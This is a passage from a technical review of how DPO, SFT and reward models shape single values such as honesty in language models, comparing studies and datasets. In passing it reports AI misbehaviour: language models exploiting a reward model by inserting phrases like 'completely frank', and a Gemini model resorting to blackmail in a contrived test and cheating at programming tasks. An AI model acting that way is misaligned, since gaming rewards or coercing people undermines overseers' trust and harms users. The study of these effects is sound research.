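They suspected that the answers in the pairs were too unlike what the Alpaca model would write. Further SFT, on safe answers from the preference dataset, raised DPO's result to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs with two safe answers raised it to 95.8%, but made the model's answers less helpful. Together, these steps closed about 40 points of the 44-point gap between DPO and PPO without changing the DPO algorithm. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own answers,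 labelled by a reward model, raised the result to 99.9%, but PPO's answers were still far more helpful.

### An implicit reward depends more on wording

A DPO model can rank answers by their implicit rewards, so researchers can compare it directly with a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using the same data, loss and starting models.

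In the researchers' simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed. After training, both the separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the separate reward model was right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DPO had raised the implicit reward for agreeing in the four phrasings used in training but lowered it in other phrasings.

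The reason lies in what a training step changes. If the internal representations stay fixed, one step on a pair changes a separate reward model's score for some new answer $\bar y$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_c}-h_{x,y_r}\big\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the representation of a prompt with its answer, η is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number. The new answer's reward rises if its representation is closer to that of the chosen answer than to that of the rejected one, even if it shares no words with either. Representations capture a good deal of meaning, so the rewards of paraphrases rise together. DPO's implicit reward, by contrast, is calculated from token probabilities, which have to add up to one, so making "Yes" more probable as the first word takes probability away from "Certainly", although the two mean the same.

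Eight handwritten answers are an extreme case. Razin and colleagues also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two ordinary datasets, one of general chat and one of mathematics. The table gives the share of test pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
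| General chat | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward usually generalised worse than a separate reward model when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. But after training on chat, it generalised better to mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't have an explanation for that.

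Razin and colleagues also dispute part of Swamy and colleagues' account, which attributes the implicit reward's lower accuracy to writing being harder than judging. They trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the separate reward model, even though the language model couldn't produce a single correct route. A model can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may still explain why DPO produces weaker language models.

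### The language model has more to learn

A reward model reads a finished answer. A language model has to choose each word before the rest exists, so DPO must teach it which beginnings tend to lead to good endings. Shi and colleagues write this as a score $q^*$ for each token. For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole answer. For any earlier token $y_t$ it is

$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(q^*(s)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

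where $s$ is the next token as the reference model would choose it. The formula works backwards from the end, and at each step it mixes the reward with the habits of the reference model. Suppose the true reward is 1 if a reply mentions rent and 0 if it doesn't. That is a simple rule for a reward model. The corresponding $q^*$ for the opening word "Congratulations" depends on how often the reference model gets round to rent after starting that way.

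DPO can therefore need more data than a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token answers in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the error of an ideal estimator for the reward model shrinks like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error shrinks like $d/n$. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, the first expression is about 69/n and the second is 1,000/n. The estimator that achieves the first rate is impractical to compute, and the practical one has a weaker guarantee. Still, the same pattern appeared when they trained GPT-2 on between 1,000 and 9,000 real pairs. The reward model's advantage in ranking new pairs was clearer when there were fewer training pairs.

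A language model with too little capacity also has to compromise between answers, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example where correct labels lowered the average reward. Tuning with a reward model handles this better in theory because it maximises the average reward of the answers the model gives, whereas DPO maximises the fit to the preference pairs.

### How large the difference is on ordinary benchmarks

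Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They trained Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both. They averaged the results over 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions.

| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
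|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Its largest gains were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3). But on truthfulness it was 2.5 points worse on average, and DPO did better with four of the five datasets. The truthfulness test uses questions that invite popular misconceptions, so it doesn't measure candour about somebody's business plan, but it is the closest thing to a single value in the comparison.

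The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on 14 datasets, the models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

Xu and colleagues found larger gaps. On a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On hard programming problems, PPO raised the share solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, and the DPO model solved none because it had begun to write meaningless code. The programming result is weak evidence about learned reward models, though, because PPO's rewards there came from test cases that check whether a program works.

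All of these experiments used models that are small or old by 2026 standards. The explanations should still apply to current models, because they concern the losses and the data, but the size of the gap could be quite different.

### Where open developers use DPO

Developers of open models adopted DPO quickly because it is easy to run. Ivison and colleagues name Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct and Tülu 2 as strong early examples. Later recipes often combine DPO with reward models or reinforcement learning. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta repeated SFT and DPO over several rounds, using a reward model to select answers for SFT. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (2024) used DPO and then GRPO. For Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025), the Allen Institute for AI used DPO after SFT and before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. When another training stage follows DPO, it could weaken a value that DPO strengthened.

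### What changes when the target is one value

None of these comparisons trained a single value with both methods, so applying them to honesty is partly inference. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, a reward model saves the most labelled pairs compared with DPO when the reward is sparse. Honesty may be such a reward, since an honesty label should depend on fewer qualities than a helpfulness label.

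A developer can also test a reward model for honesty before using it. They could give it a reply that opens with "I'll be completely frank" and then praises the sales forecast. A high score would show that the model has learned to reward the phrase instead of honesty. A developer can test a DPO model's implicit reward in the same way, but only after training the language model, and the results on reworded answers are less reliable.

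The developer can also reuse a reward model on new prompts. A reward model trained to score honesty in replies about business plans could score replies about manuscripts or medical decisions, without anyone labelling new pairs. How well this works depends on the reward model. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training half of a mathematics benchmark, Ivison and colleagues raised Tülu 2's score on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. Their 13-billion-parameter reward model did worse on new kinds of prompts than on those it had learned from.

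Adding rewards together is another advantage. A developer who wants candour without cruelty can train one reward model for honesty and one for kindness, then maximise

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{honesty}}(x,y)+\lambda\,r_{\text{kindness}}(x,y)$$

To change the balance, the developer changes λ and repeats the reinforcement learning. With ordinary DPO, the developer has to build the balance into the labels, as Xu and colleagues did with their rule that safety comes first. Changing it then means relabelling every pair in which the two values conflict.

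The main danger of a reward model is that the language model can learn to exploit it. During PPO, the language model keeps producing new answers, and training reinforces whichever ones score well. If "completely frank" earns points, the model will use the phrase more often. When Ivison and colleagues trained for three passes over the prompts instead of one, the model kept improving on a benchmark judged by GPT-4, whose preferences the reward model had learned to imitate. But its scores for mathematics and for following precise instructions rose at first and then fell.

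DPO only partly avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, any model that PPO reaches by exploiting a reward model also minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen answers in the honesty pairs often contain the phrase, DPO will also teach the model to use it. But ordinary DPO doesn't generate new answers during training, so it can't find shortcuts that are missing from the pairs.

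DPO takes 9 hours, compared with more than 3 days for training with a separate reward model. This matters especially in research, because a study that trains a separate copy of the model for each value, as Andy Liu et al. did, faces that difference for every copy.

A disadvantage of DPO is that the developer's idea of honesty is expressed only in the preference pairs. Suppose none of them involves a user who has already signed the lease. A reward model trained on those pairs would also have to generalise to that case, but the developer could check how it scores replies to that user, and correct it, before using it to train the language model. With DPO, the developer would first see a mistake in the finished model's replies.

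## What does the supervised stage before DPO do, and can its data be value-neutral?

The SFT examples a model is trained on before DPO can teach it values, even when nobody chose them for that purpose. A researcher who wants to know what DPO did therefore has to know what SFT did first. One way to make this easier is to remove everything related to the values under study from the SFT data.

### What SFT does for DPO

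The loss that SFT minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $D$ is a set of instructions $x$ with example answers $y$. Each training step makes the tokens of the example answers more probable, which is how a base model learns to answer a question and then stop. Preference pairs are a poor way to teach this, because the rejected answer is usually a proper answer too, so comparing the two gives little information about the format.

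SFT also makes good answers probable enough for DPO to work on. If a model almost never writes a coherent critique of a business plan, it will be hard to train it to do so with DPO, as the log-odds example showed.

The finished SFT model usually also serves as the reference model, so its behaviour becomes the default. If it flatters users, the KL penalty applies to becoming more candid but not to flattering them as often as before.

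SFT trains the model to reproduce an example answer without distinguishing between its parts. Suppose an answer explains how work visas operate and adds that immigration is good for the economy. Training makes both the facts and the opinion more probable, and there is no rejected answer to show which part mattered. The model can pick up tone, length and refusals in the same way.

### Why a researcher would want neutral data

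Suppose a model gives candid feedback 70% of the time after SFT and DPO. If the SFT data contained hundreds of frank reviews, much of that candour may have come from them. Subtracting the rate measured just before DPO from the rate after it shows how much DPO changed, whether or not the SFT data is neutral.

Subtraction still leaves two problems. A model that is already candid 95% of the time can improve by only 5 percentage points, so even excellent preference pairs would seem to do little. The effect of DPO can also depend on what SFT taught. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO more easily strengthens a stance the SFT model already favours than reverses it. The same honesty pairs could therefore seem much more effective after one SFT dataset than after another.

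Andy Liu et al. also had practical reasons for training their own SFT models. They wanted to compare several families of open models, and not every family has a public version trained with SFT alone. Where such versions exist, training may already have shifted their values a good deal. By doing the SFT themselves, they could also use the same data for every family.

### Removing 66 values from an instruction dataset

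They started from the SFT data for Tulu 3, a public mixture of instructions and answers from many sources. They sampled about 50,000 examples and gave each one to Qwen-3.6-27B, an open model, with descriptions of their 66 values. Qwen had to list every value the example involved. A value counted if the answer displayed or violated it, or if the user's message called for it.

A filter that checks the user's message as well as the answer excludes more examples than one that only looks for value-laden answers. If a user asked for comments on the candle-shop plan and the answer only corrected the spelling, the example should still count as relevant to honest feedback and be removed, because training on it could teach the model not to mention the missing rent.

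Andy Liu et al. discarded every example that involved at least one value. They then sampled from the remainder so that each source kept roughly its original share, which left 19,748 examples. Just over half are mathematics or programming. They used this set to train four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Each resulting model was the starting point for 49 DPO runs, one per value. (The other 17 values had too few preference pairs.)

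Some sources were much harder to clean than others. Getting 1,895 usable examples from FLAN v2, a collection of standard language tasks, required sampling 2,074, while getting 1,079 from WildGuardMix, a safety collection, required sampling 10,313.

Even so, about 12% of the final set comes from WildGuardMix and two other safety collections. Andy Liu et al. left principles that a model would refuse to violate, such as not helping to build weapons, off their list of 66 values. A plain refusal of a dangerous request may therefore involve none of the listed values and pass the filter. The set can still teach a model to refuse, so it is neutral only with respect to that list.

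The filter also depends on how strictly the judge reads the list. Two of the values are avoiding unnecessary padding and carrying out clear requests without needless questions. Almost every answer either does these things or fails to, so a very strict judge would remove almost every example. The prompt therefore told Qwen that most examples should involve no value, and that it should list a value only if a careful reader would agree that it was at stake. The neutral examples are those in which Qwen found no value clearly at stake.

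Andy Liu et al. report only one check on the finished set, a comparison of its sources with those of Tulu 3. The sources' shares agree to within about one percentage point, so the filter did not distort the mixture. This comparison doesn't show how many relevant examples Qwen missed, which would take a check by hand. They also don't compare the result with a model trained on an unfiltered set of the same size, which would show whether the filtering changed the model's values.

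### Ordinary instruction data can teach opinions

Bhatia and colleagues had good reason to worry about unfiltered data. They trained separate copies of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two popular SFT datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and they used about 256,000 English examples. Alpaca has about 47,000 training examples, which an older OpenAI model generated from 175 handwritten ones. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach values.

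The two datasets gave the same base model different stances. SFT on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. SFT on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. The other models and topics showed the same general pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers, so the choice of judge seems to matter little.

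The models appear to have imitated the stances in the data. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples close to their test questions and classified the stances of those too. Of the examples they found, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets also differ in size and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stance, but in each case the model moved towards the most common stance in its data.

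The changes came early in training. When the Llama model was trained on WildChat, its neutrality on immigration was close to its peak after 9% of the steps. The researchers saved the model only every 500 steps, and this was roughly the first saved copy, so the change could have happened sooner. A developer therefore can't assume that a short SFT stage will leave a model's values unchanged.

WildChat's neutral examples also reflect a value of a kind. In a sample of 500, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The researchers attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers. A model trained on these refusals learns to avoid contested questions, which is a policy about how to treat users. Andy Liu et al. include reticence about political opinions among their 66 values, so their filter would reject a dataset full of such refusals.

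### DPO from three kinds of starting model

If SFT gives a model values of its own, DPO might work better without it. Arora and colleagues tested DPO from three kinds of starting model: base models, models trained with SFT, and instruct models, which had also had further training such as preference tuning. They trained separate copies for each of 15 values, using β = 0.1 and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also tried asking for the value explicitly in a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model.

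The table gives the percentage of responses in which their detector found the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

| Starting model | Neither | Prompt only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2 base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral Nemo base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 SFT | 3.0 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
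| Llama 3.1 instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2 instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Nemo instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

DPO alone added between 3.5 and 8.9 points to the base models, but less than 2 points to any of the others. This is surprising if SFT is supposed to prepare a model for DPO. The base models' low starting rates don't explain the difference, because it remains in log-odds, where DPO moved the Llama base model's average rate by about 1.9 and the SFT model's by about 0.3.

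DPO was probably doing some of what SFT normally does. The system prompt had practically no effect on the base models before DPO, but adding the same prompt after DPO raised Llama's rate from 8.8% to 27.4%. The preference pairs seem to have taught the base model to follow instructions as well as to express the value, and a researcher who starts from a base model can't easily separate the two effects. The table shows only how often a value appears, not how good the answers are, so it is not an argument for skipping SFT.

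For models that could already follow instructions, the prompt produced most of the gain. It raised the OLMo instruct model from 2.7% to 53.8%, and DPO then added only 2.6 points. Reporting only the combined figure would make DPO look far more effective than it was.

The starting model also mattered when the target was deception. With both DPO and the prompt, the base models expressed deception more often than any other value. In the SFT and instruct models, transparency was the most common value and deception wasn't in the top five. This difference must come from the earlier training rather than the small number of preference pairs for deception (1,780), because the base models learned from the same pairs.

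All of these models had 8 to 13 billion parameters. Training every parameter instead of using LoRA might well have moved the SFT and instruct models further. The averages also hide large differences between values.

### General helpfulness data can weaken a value

SFT can also weaken a value that a model already has. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They ran SFT on one copy with Dolly, a general dataset of tasks such as question answering, brainstorming and summarising, and on another copy with Magicoder, a programming dataset. Both runs used 5,000 examples and the same settings.

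Seawell and colleagues tested the models on ANIMA, a benchmark of questions that bear on the treatment of animals. A small Gemini model scored each answer on criteria such as whether it acknowledged that animals can suffer. They also trained two more copies with GRPO, using reward models and different prompts.

| Training after the compassion texts | ANIMA score, 30 English questions |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
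| SFT on general helpfulness | 35.7% |
| SFT on programming | 65.2% |
| GRPO on general helpfulness | 15.4% |
| GRPO on programming | 30.3% |

SFT on helpfulness data lowered the score by about 25 points (95% confidence interval 16 to 33). The small rise after SFT on programming could be due to chance. On 84 questions in other languages, the helpfulness model again scored lowest, at 22.9%, compared with 38.6% before SFT and 48.6% after SFT on programming.

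One of the questions came from a farmer whose land was overrun by wild horses. The helpfulness model recommended culling and fencing and gave a price per head. The programming model also suggested culling, but mentioned the difficulty of doing so humanely and added fertility control and rehoming. The helpfulness model's reply treats the question only as one of logistics, though nothing in it is hostile to animals.

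This suggests how harmless examples could weaken a value. A model trained on thousands of practical questions with purely practical answers learns to answer such questions that way, including those about animals. Programming examples look nothing like a farmer's question, so they may interfere less. Seawell and colleagues similarly propose that general helpfulness and compassion rely on overlapping internal representations, but they did not measure those representations.

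One explanation for part of the drop is that Dolly, which contains errors and badly written answers, made the model worse in general. About a tenth of a small sample of the helpfulness model's outputs were incoherent, and an incoherent answer will also fail to show compassion. The model's score on the benchmark's control questions fell from 56% to 22%.

The GRPO results also show that programming data isn't always safe. GRPO on only 1,500 programming prompts halved the compassion score. The two GRPO runs used different reward models, so they don't isolate the effect of the subject matter. They do show that the effect of training on a value depends on the method and the reward as well as the topic.

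Seawell and colleagues ran a second benchmark, on general moral reasoning, but its results are hard to interpret. In one run on 67 English questions, the programming model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points. In another run, which also covered Malay and Hindi, it led by only 2.8 points on the same English questions. The ANIMA result is more consistent, but it rests on one small model and one judge. Without a third kind of data, such as mathematics, we also can't tell whether programming data does unusually little harm or Dolly does unusually more.

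Nobody had filtered Dolly for compassion, so the experiment doesn't show that a filtered dataset would do the same damage. A filter like the one Andy Liu et al. used should remove a question about culling horses, because the question itself calls for compassion. But the filter would keep a question about repairing a fence, and a few thousand such examples could still teach the model to give brisk, practical answers.

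### Gemini, and the limits of filtering

Some evidence suggests that SFT also matters a great deal in commercial models. In a 2026 post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. Both versions behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe requests, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT together.

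The post is an informal update, and the team warns that the finding may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. The post also can't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining. For single-value DPO, the finding mainly implies that a developer who looks only at the preference stage could miss most of what determines a model's behaviour.

A follow-up post from Google DeepMind reports that removing offending examples from the SFT data is often a surprisingly ineffective way to control SFT's effects. The team studied odd behaviours that Gemini showed after SFT, including doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3, and varied which model had written the answers. Both behaviours appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely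 did not when the team used the original Olmo answers, which other companies' models had written.

The team then looked for the examples responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date. When the team replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's, the confusion about dates went away. When they deleted the same prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, the confusion hardly changed. The same pattern held for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

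So the other Gemini answers passed on the habit even without the examples most closely connected to it. The team does not know why. The filter may have missed milder traces of the behaviour, or the model may have inferred from the remaining answers what sort of assistant it was supposed to be and adopted the habit as part of that role. Replacing answers works better than deleting them, perhaps because it gives the model something else to imitate.

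These are preliminary results on one model. Andy Liu et al.'s filter was also much broader than the filters in this experiment, which removed between 5% and 7% of the prompts. But the same thing could happen on a smaller scale in this experiment's data. Nearly a tenth of the neutral set comes from conversations with GPT-4. None of those conversations should involve frank feedback on a business plan, but they may still reflect GPT-4's general manner, which a model could extend to business plans.

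### What a value-neutral set can promise

Andy Liu et al.'s filter should remove most of the obvious demonstrations of the 66 values. This makes it less likely that SFT has already taught a model honesty before DPO trains it on the honesty pairs, so DPO can change the model more. The filtered model will still have values, because the base model has already learned from human writing. If the SFT data has no example of how to respond to a weak business plan, the model responds using habits from pretraining and from the rest of the SFT data.

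Changes can be credited to DPO even if the SFT data isn't perfectly neutral, because for each base model, all 49 copies started from the same SFT model and differed only in the preference pairs they were trained on. If the copy trained on honest feedback becomes more candid and the copy trained on legal advice does not, SFT can't explain the difference.

It is less certain that the same pairs would have the same effect from another starting point. All four base models went through the same neutral SFT set, so agreement between them can't tell us whether this is true. A better test would be to repeat some of the DPO runs after SFT on the same prompts with answers from a different model. The Gemini experiments suggest that using a different model's answers would change the starting values more than a stricter filter would.

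A developer who just wants an honest assistant has no reason to keep the SFT data neutral and would do better to include good examples of candour. They should still measure honesty after SFT, before starting DPO. Otherwise they might spend a lot of effort improving preference pairs when the SFT examples produced most of the result.

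## What do preference pairs chosen for a single value teach?

A preference pair records which answer was preferred but not why, so DPO can strengthen any trait that regularly separates chosen answers from rejected ones, whether or not it is part of the value the pairs are meant to teach. Suppose the candid answers in an honesty dataset are also longer and less friendly than the flattering ones. A model can then lower the loss by being more candid, writing more or being less friendly, and it will probably do some of each.

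### Features that give away the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, offer a simple way to measure this problem. Take a feature $f$ that equals 1 if an answer has some property, such as bullet points, and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}_f=\Pr\big(f(y_c)>f(y_r)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(f(y_c)=f(y_r)\big)$$

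This is how often someone could pick out the chosen answer by looking only at that property and guessing when the answers tie. For a property the model should ignore, it ought to be one half. If the property turns up independently in the two answers, with probability $p_c$ in chosen ones and $p_r$ in rejected ones, the accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_c-p_r)$$

For example, if 80% of the candid answers lack a friendly greeting and only 30% of the flattering ones do, a missing greeting identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't change that figure.

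A dataset can also be balanced overall but unbalanced within each subject. Candid answers might be colder than flattering ones on business plans and warmer by the same amount on health. Across the whole dataset, coldness then doesn't predict which answer is preferred, but the model can tell the subject from the prompt, so it can learn to be cold about business and warm about health.

Curci and colleagues tested preference pairs in which a larger model always writes the chosen answer and a smaller one always writes the rejected answer. Any consistent difference in style between the two models then helps to predict which answer is chosen. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on the same prompts with different sets of answers. Training on the original answers, which came from many models and had been ranked by a judge model, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. With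 answers from a single pair of models, the average hardly changed (−0.1 points across several such pairs). Yet the single-pair runs had larger margins during training and ranked more pairs correctly, so a developer watching the training curves would have preferred them. The judge may account for some of the difference in benchmark scores, but using more models without a judge also recovered part of it.

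A developer building honesty pairs could easily make the same mistake, for instance by having one model write all the candid reviews and another write all the flattering ones.

### Length, formatting and tone

The best evidence on unintended signals concerns length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that when chosen answers are systematically longer, the DPO gradient itself pushes the model towards longer answers. A long answer continues past the point where a short one would end, so training on it makes the model less likely to stop there.

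Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, added an irrelevant signal to preference data to test how much of it DPO would learn. They signed every answer in UltraFeedback with a first name associated with a gender and a race, and had 60 simulated annotators vote on the pairs. If two answers were otherwise equal, an annotator with the average bias would pick the one signed with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time. The model used both kinds of name equally often before DPO, but used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96 afterwards.

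DPO can exaggerate a small bias, as the formula for the best model shows. If raters share a log-odds bias of $c$ towards some attribute, the best model's odds of showing that attribute are $e^{c/\beta}$ times the reference model's. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 52.5% of the time, which is a bias of 0.1. At β = 0.1, perfect training would multiply the odds of the longer answer by 2.7.

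The effect was weaker with real annotators. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, in which 227 people judged 10,461 comparisons, and found that DPO made answers longer and taught the model the annotators' preference for Markdown formatting. When they added a term to the loss for the annotators' bias towards length, answers lengthened by about half as much, and their judged quality did not fall.

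They also proved that votes alone can't show whether an attribute is better or whether all the annotators are equally biased towards it. This is a problem when the value is honesty. A candid review has to name the missing rent and explain why it matters, which takes more words than "I love it!", so honesty requires some extra length. The rest may come from a labeller who mistakes detail for candour. The developer has to decide how much length to allow, because the labels don't determine this.

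DPO can shorten answers too. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used DPO to update a model's factual knowledge. The chosen answers followed a short template, and many rejected answers were longer. Ordinary DPO cut the model's answers from 28 words to 15. Some of the long rejected answers were correct and gave reasons, so making them less probable also made the model less likely to give reasons.

Tone is harder to count than words, and the evidence on it is less direct. Ferrara and colleagues tested signatures, length and formatting but not warmth. Their result with a planted signature suggests that a model would learn coldness from honesty pairs if coldness predicted the label well enough, though we can only guess how much.

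### Three ways to build the pairs

The three main studies of value training build their pairs quite differently.

| | Arora and colleagues | Andy Liu et al. | Bhatia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | Four public preference datasets | Six public preference datasets | Written by Qwen2.5-72B for the experiment |
| Chosen answer | The only one that expresses the value | The one a judge clearly favours on that value | The one with the desired stance |
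| Amount of data | 637 to 66,509 pairs per value | 4,000 pairs per value | 9,453 pairs on 11 topics |
| Human check | 100 answers per value | None reported | 100 pairs |

For Arora and colleagues, a small Mistral model listed the values in each answer separately, and a pair qualified if the target value appeared on only one of the two lists. Andy Liu et al. instead showed both answers to Qwen-3.6-27B and asked which better followed a principle such as "The AI should prioritize giving honest, constructive feedback on creative work". It could choose A, B or neither. They read off its probability for each reply and kept a pair if

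$$\big|p(\text{A})-p(\text{B})\big|\ge 0.5$$

Probabilities of 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for neither would pass, with a gap of 0.6.

Bhatia and colleagues had one model answer each of a set of existing prompts on contested topics twice. In the system prompt, they told it to strongly support a position for one answer and to strongly oppose it for the other. They made two versions of the dataset, one with the supporting answers labelled as chosen and one with the labels reversed.

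### Whether the labels are right

Arora and colleagues did the most thorough human check. For each value, three annotators read the same 100 chosen answers and ticked any values they saw from a list of the target and three decoys. On average, at least one annotator ticked the target for 77% of answers. The figure was 99% for violence and 97% for deception, but only 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. Empathy has the least reliable labels but by far the largest dataset, while violence has the smallest.

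Agreement from one annotator in three is a lenient standard. For 46% of the answers, the three annotators ticked no value in common. A stronger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, ticked the target value for 81% of the chosen answers, but it ticked about five of the 16 options per answer. That many random guesses would include the target 29% of the time.

The annotators also checked only the answer in each pair that was supposed to have the value, not the one that was supposed to lack it. If the Mistral model missed the honesty in a frank reply, that reply could end up as the rejected answer in an honesty pair.

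Swapping labels roughly cancels out whatever else made answers win with the original raters, such as general quality or length. Across the 15 values, those raters had rejected the value-expressing answer in about 52% of pairs, so these features end up on the chosen side about as often as on the rejected side. Features that accompany the value itself don't cancel out. If honest answers tend to be longer, the chosen answers still tend to be longer after the swap. The balance is worse for some values. For violence, 64% of the pairs are swapped, so that model trains mostly towards answers that raters had rejected.

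Andy Liu et al. compared answers side by side, which avoids the problem of one list omitting a value. It also allows pairs in which both answers are fairly honest but one is clearly more so. But the gap they measure is the judge's confidence, which can be high even when the difference between the answers is small. Their example of the labelling prompt has two answers to a confused question about whether Darwin or Shakespeare was a "music artist". Both answers deny it and describe the two men's careers, and the main difference is that one adds that Shakespeare's works often involve songs. A judge could be sure which answer gives the better overall impression, but the pair would teach very little about honesty.

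### Whether the pairs isolate the value

Andy Liu et al. separated the values more carefully than Arora and colleagues did. In Arora and colleagues' earlier study, the same pair can appear in several datasets if one answer is, say, both more honest and more empathetic. The dataset sizes also differ a hundredfold, so a comparison between two values may partly reflect how much data each one had. Andy Liu et al. used a matching algorithm that assigned each pair to at most one value, favoured pairs whose answers differed most clearly on that value, and gave every value 4,000 pairs.

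The two answers in a pair assigned to honesty may also differ in other ways, though. The chosen answer may contain less padding or fewer warnings, and the algorithm didn't check for that. If training on honesty then reduces padding, the reason may be that the chosen answers had less of it. To find out whether a model itself connects two values, researchers would first have to measure how often both differ within the same pairs.

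The pairs that Bhatia and colleagues generated are more tightly controlled because a single model wrote both answers to the same prompt, so the label can't be inferred from a general difference between two writers. The team read 100 pairs and found that the answers consistently took the intended sides.

Even so, the instructions affected more than the answers' stance. In one published example, about reproductive rights, the supporting answer mentions "Pro-choice advocates, like myself", while the opposing one describes its side without claiming to belong to it. In another, on what people can do about climate change, the supporting answer lists steps, while the opposing one mostly warns about economic costs and so answers the question less directly. DPO on such pairs could teach a model to claim personal opinions or to answer questions more or less directly. Reversing the labels doesn't remove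 these differences, because they switch between the preferred and rejected answers along with the stance.

This recipe would be easy to adapt to the candle shop example. A developer could ask one model for a candid review and a flattering one, both warm and with the same length, layout and greeting. But the answers may become caricatures. A model trained to avoid gushing praise may still mention the missing rent only in the last line, because none of the rejected answers had such a subtle fault.

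### The value gap in ordinary preference data

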